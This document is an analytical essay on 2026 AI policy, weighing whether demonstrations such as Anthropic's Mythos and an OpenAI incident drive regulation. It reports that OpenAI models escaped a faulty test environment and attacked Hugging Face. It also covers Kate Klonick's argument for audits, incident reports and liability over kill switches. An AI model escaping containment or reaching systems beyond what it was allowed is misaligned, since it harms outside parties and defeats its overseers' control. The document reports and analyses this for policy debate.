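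**The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic** started before the Mythos announcement. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models without restrictions, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. On 5 June, Trump told national security agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use. CFR, a foreign policy think tank, says people largely regard this as a response to the dispute. The export directive came a week later, so it could have been partly a punishment.

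The dispute may explain why Anthropic received a legal order when OpenAI received only a request, but it can't explain why OpenAI also had to delay a model, or why the government lifted the directive after Anthropic improved its safeguards.

**Electoral pressure** is a better explanation for the September accord than for the June order. Voters were already unhappy with AI in April, but the share who made it a priority rose fastest after August. By late September, the election was five weeks away, and an accord let the president show that he was doing something without imposing a law on the industry. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress, so the companies also had a reason to sign: a voluntary deal might weaken the case for stricter rules. Still, Republicans probably would not have let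 the Senate talks fail just before the election if electoral pressure had been very strong.

The idea of self-regulation also predated the Hugging Face disclosure. By mid-July, the White House was already reviewing a proposal for an industry body that would set standards for frontier AI, similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The incident appears to have influenced the details more than the overall approach. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls that companies promised in December should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as OpenAI's models did in the incident.

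A demonstration can also change policy without changing anyone's mind. In *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, Curi (2026) writes that the White House's AI task force had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". If some officials had always wanted more control over frontier models, Mythos may only have helped them win an argument, much as Mowshowitz thinks GPT-5 gave officials on the other side a talking point. This account would also explain why policy kept changing direction, with a cancelled signing, a voluntary order and a temporary ban all within a month.

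None of the leading opponents of regulation argued that AI was too weak to matter. Trump has said that AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. Johnson called warnings about human extinction overstated, but his main objection to a moratorium was that the US would lose its lead over China. Both men appear to think AI is valuable, which counts against the complacency hypothesis as an explanation for official inaction in 2026. More evidence of AI's power might strengthen their belief that the US must not slow down.

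### Europe had rules first

The European Union is an exception, because it adopted binding rules before anything like Mythos appeared. Its AI Act came into force in 2024 and includes duties on safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models (CGTN, 2026). The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT did not prompt the legislation, though it may have influenced the final rules for general-purpose models.

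Governments can adopt frontier safety rules without a frightening demonstration, at least when they have already begun work on a broad AI law. The US Congress had no such law in progress, and each shock set off a new debate about whether to have one.

Europe's binding rules didn't guarantee that it could examine Mythos, however. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later because of the American export directive. The United States had only a voluntary testing framework, but for those weeks it, rather than the EU, could decide who used the model because Anthropic is an American company.

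### Demonstrations built for officials

Some organisations are trying to show policymakers the risks of AI before the next incident. CivAI, a non-profit, builds interactive software that lets officials try out what generative AI can do, including making deepfakes and writing convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords. CivAI aims to give them an intuitive understanding of the risk that a written report might not convey.

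These demonstrations are closer to ChatGPT in 2022 than to Mythos, because officials get to use the AI themselves. They could correct a legislator's low opinion of AI if that legislator knows only a free chatbot. But a convincing deepfake of a senator's voice doesn't require a frontier model, so a legislator who hears one may well leave wanting a law against deepfakes rather than safety rules for frontier models. A demonstration that builds support for frontier safety rules would have to show something only the strongest models can do, and many of those abilities are dangerous to show or dull to watch.

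No published study appears to have measured whether such demonstrations change officials' votes or opinions. Testimonials from legislators wouldn't settle the question, because those who agree to see a demonstration are probably already more interested in the subject, and those who later vote for a testing bill might have done so anyway.

Researchers could randomly assign some legislators to a demonstration and others to a written briefing of the same length. Congress is rather small for such a trial. With half of its 535 members in each group and opinion otherwise evenly split, a difference between the groups would have to be at least 12 percentage points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With the roughly 7,400 state legislators, it would have to be about three points. Legislators in different states vote on different bills, so researchers would have to ask them all about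 the same hypothetical one, and many would decline to take part.

Official testing of models may also work as a demonstration. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, and Platformer quotes a *New York Times* report that the White House's review process could resemble one being developed in Britain. Ministers may find their government's own experts more credible than a campaign group or a company selling a product. These experts can also test the newest models, so officials don't have to guess from products that are months old. In the US, the head of the NSA, whose agency had used Mythos, was among those who expressed grave concern about the latest models. But dealing with hacking threats is part of the NSA's job, so this doesn't show that trying a model would alarm other officials as much.

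### Klonick's objection

The law professor Kate Klonick argues that frightening demonstrations can lead to the wrong rules. She says OpenAI described the Hugging Face incident as the work of models so capable and determined that they escaped, which made its apology also serve as an advertisement. She thinks the company took advantage of the crisis while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, but she doesn't think it staged the attack.

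Klonick's argument goes from the description of the failure to the choice of remedy:

1. OpenAI presents the problem as a machine that is too powerful.
2. Legislators who accept this look for a way to stop powerful machines, such as a kill switch.
3. The failures were more ordinary. OpenAI had lowered its safeguards, built a faulty test environment and exposed another company to harm, with no outside oversight.
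4. A kill switch fixes none of these, and a poorly chosen rule is hard to replace once companies and regulators have organised themselves around it.

As an example of the last point, Klonick cites website cookie notices, which have survived although they do little good. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their models, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to outsiders. People who doubt that AI is about to go rogue can still support these measures if they believe that companies sometimes cut corners.

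The dates support Klonick. The models escaped around 9 July, and OpenAI found no evidence of it until at least nine days later. By then, Hugging Face had stopped the attack. OpenAI could not have used a kill switch against an escape it didn't know about. Basu also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking, which makes the incident look more like negligence than bad luck.

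However, Klonick's account of how legislators responded is too narrow. By her own description, the Kill Switch Act would also require companies to report safety incidents. The other House bill, released the same week, covered independent audits, which are on her list. In September, ARI (2026) and many other advocacy groups called the risks from advanced AI catastrophic and possibly existential, and asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits and enforceable standards. This shows that people who fear powerful AI can want the same unglamorous rules as people who distrust its makers.

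Covino and colleagues reach a similar position, although they call the incident a "clear warning shot" about autonomous AI. Most of their proposals concern ordinary weaknesses. They recommend standard procedures for reporting incidents involving models used inside a company. They also suggest applying the June order's framework when a company first uses a model internally, rather than only before a planned release. That would address the gap that GPT-5.6 Sol exposed, although the framework would still be voluntary.

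The incident resulted from the models' capabilities as well as a failure of containment, since the models found and used a flaw that nobody had known about. A much weaker model would probably have stayed inside the same faulty environment. Careless testing therefore becomes more dangerous as models improve, which is a reason for Klonick's rules to be strictest for the companies with the most capable models.
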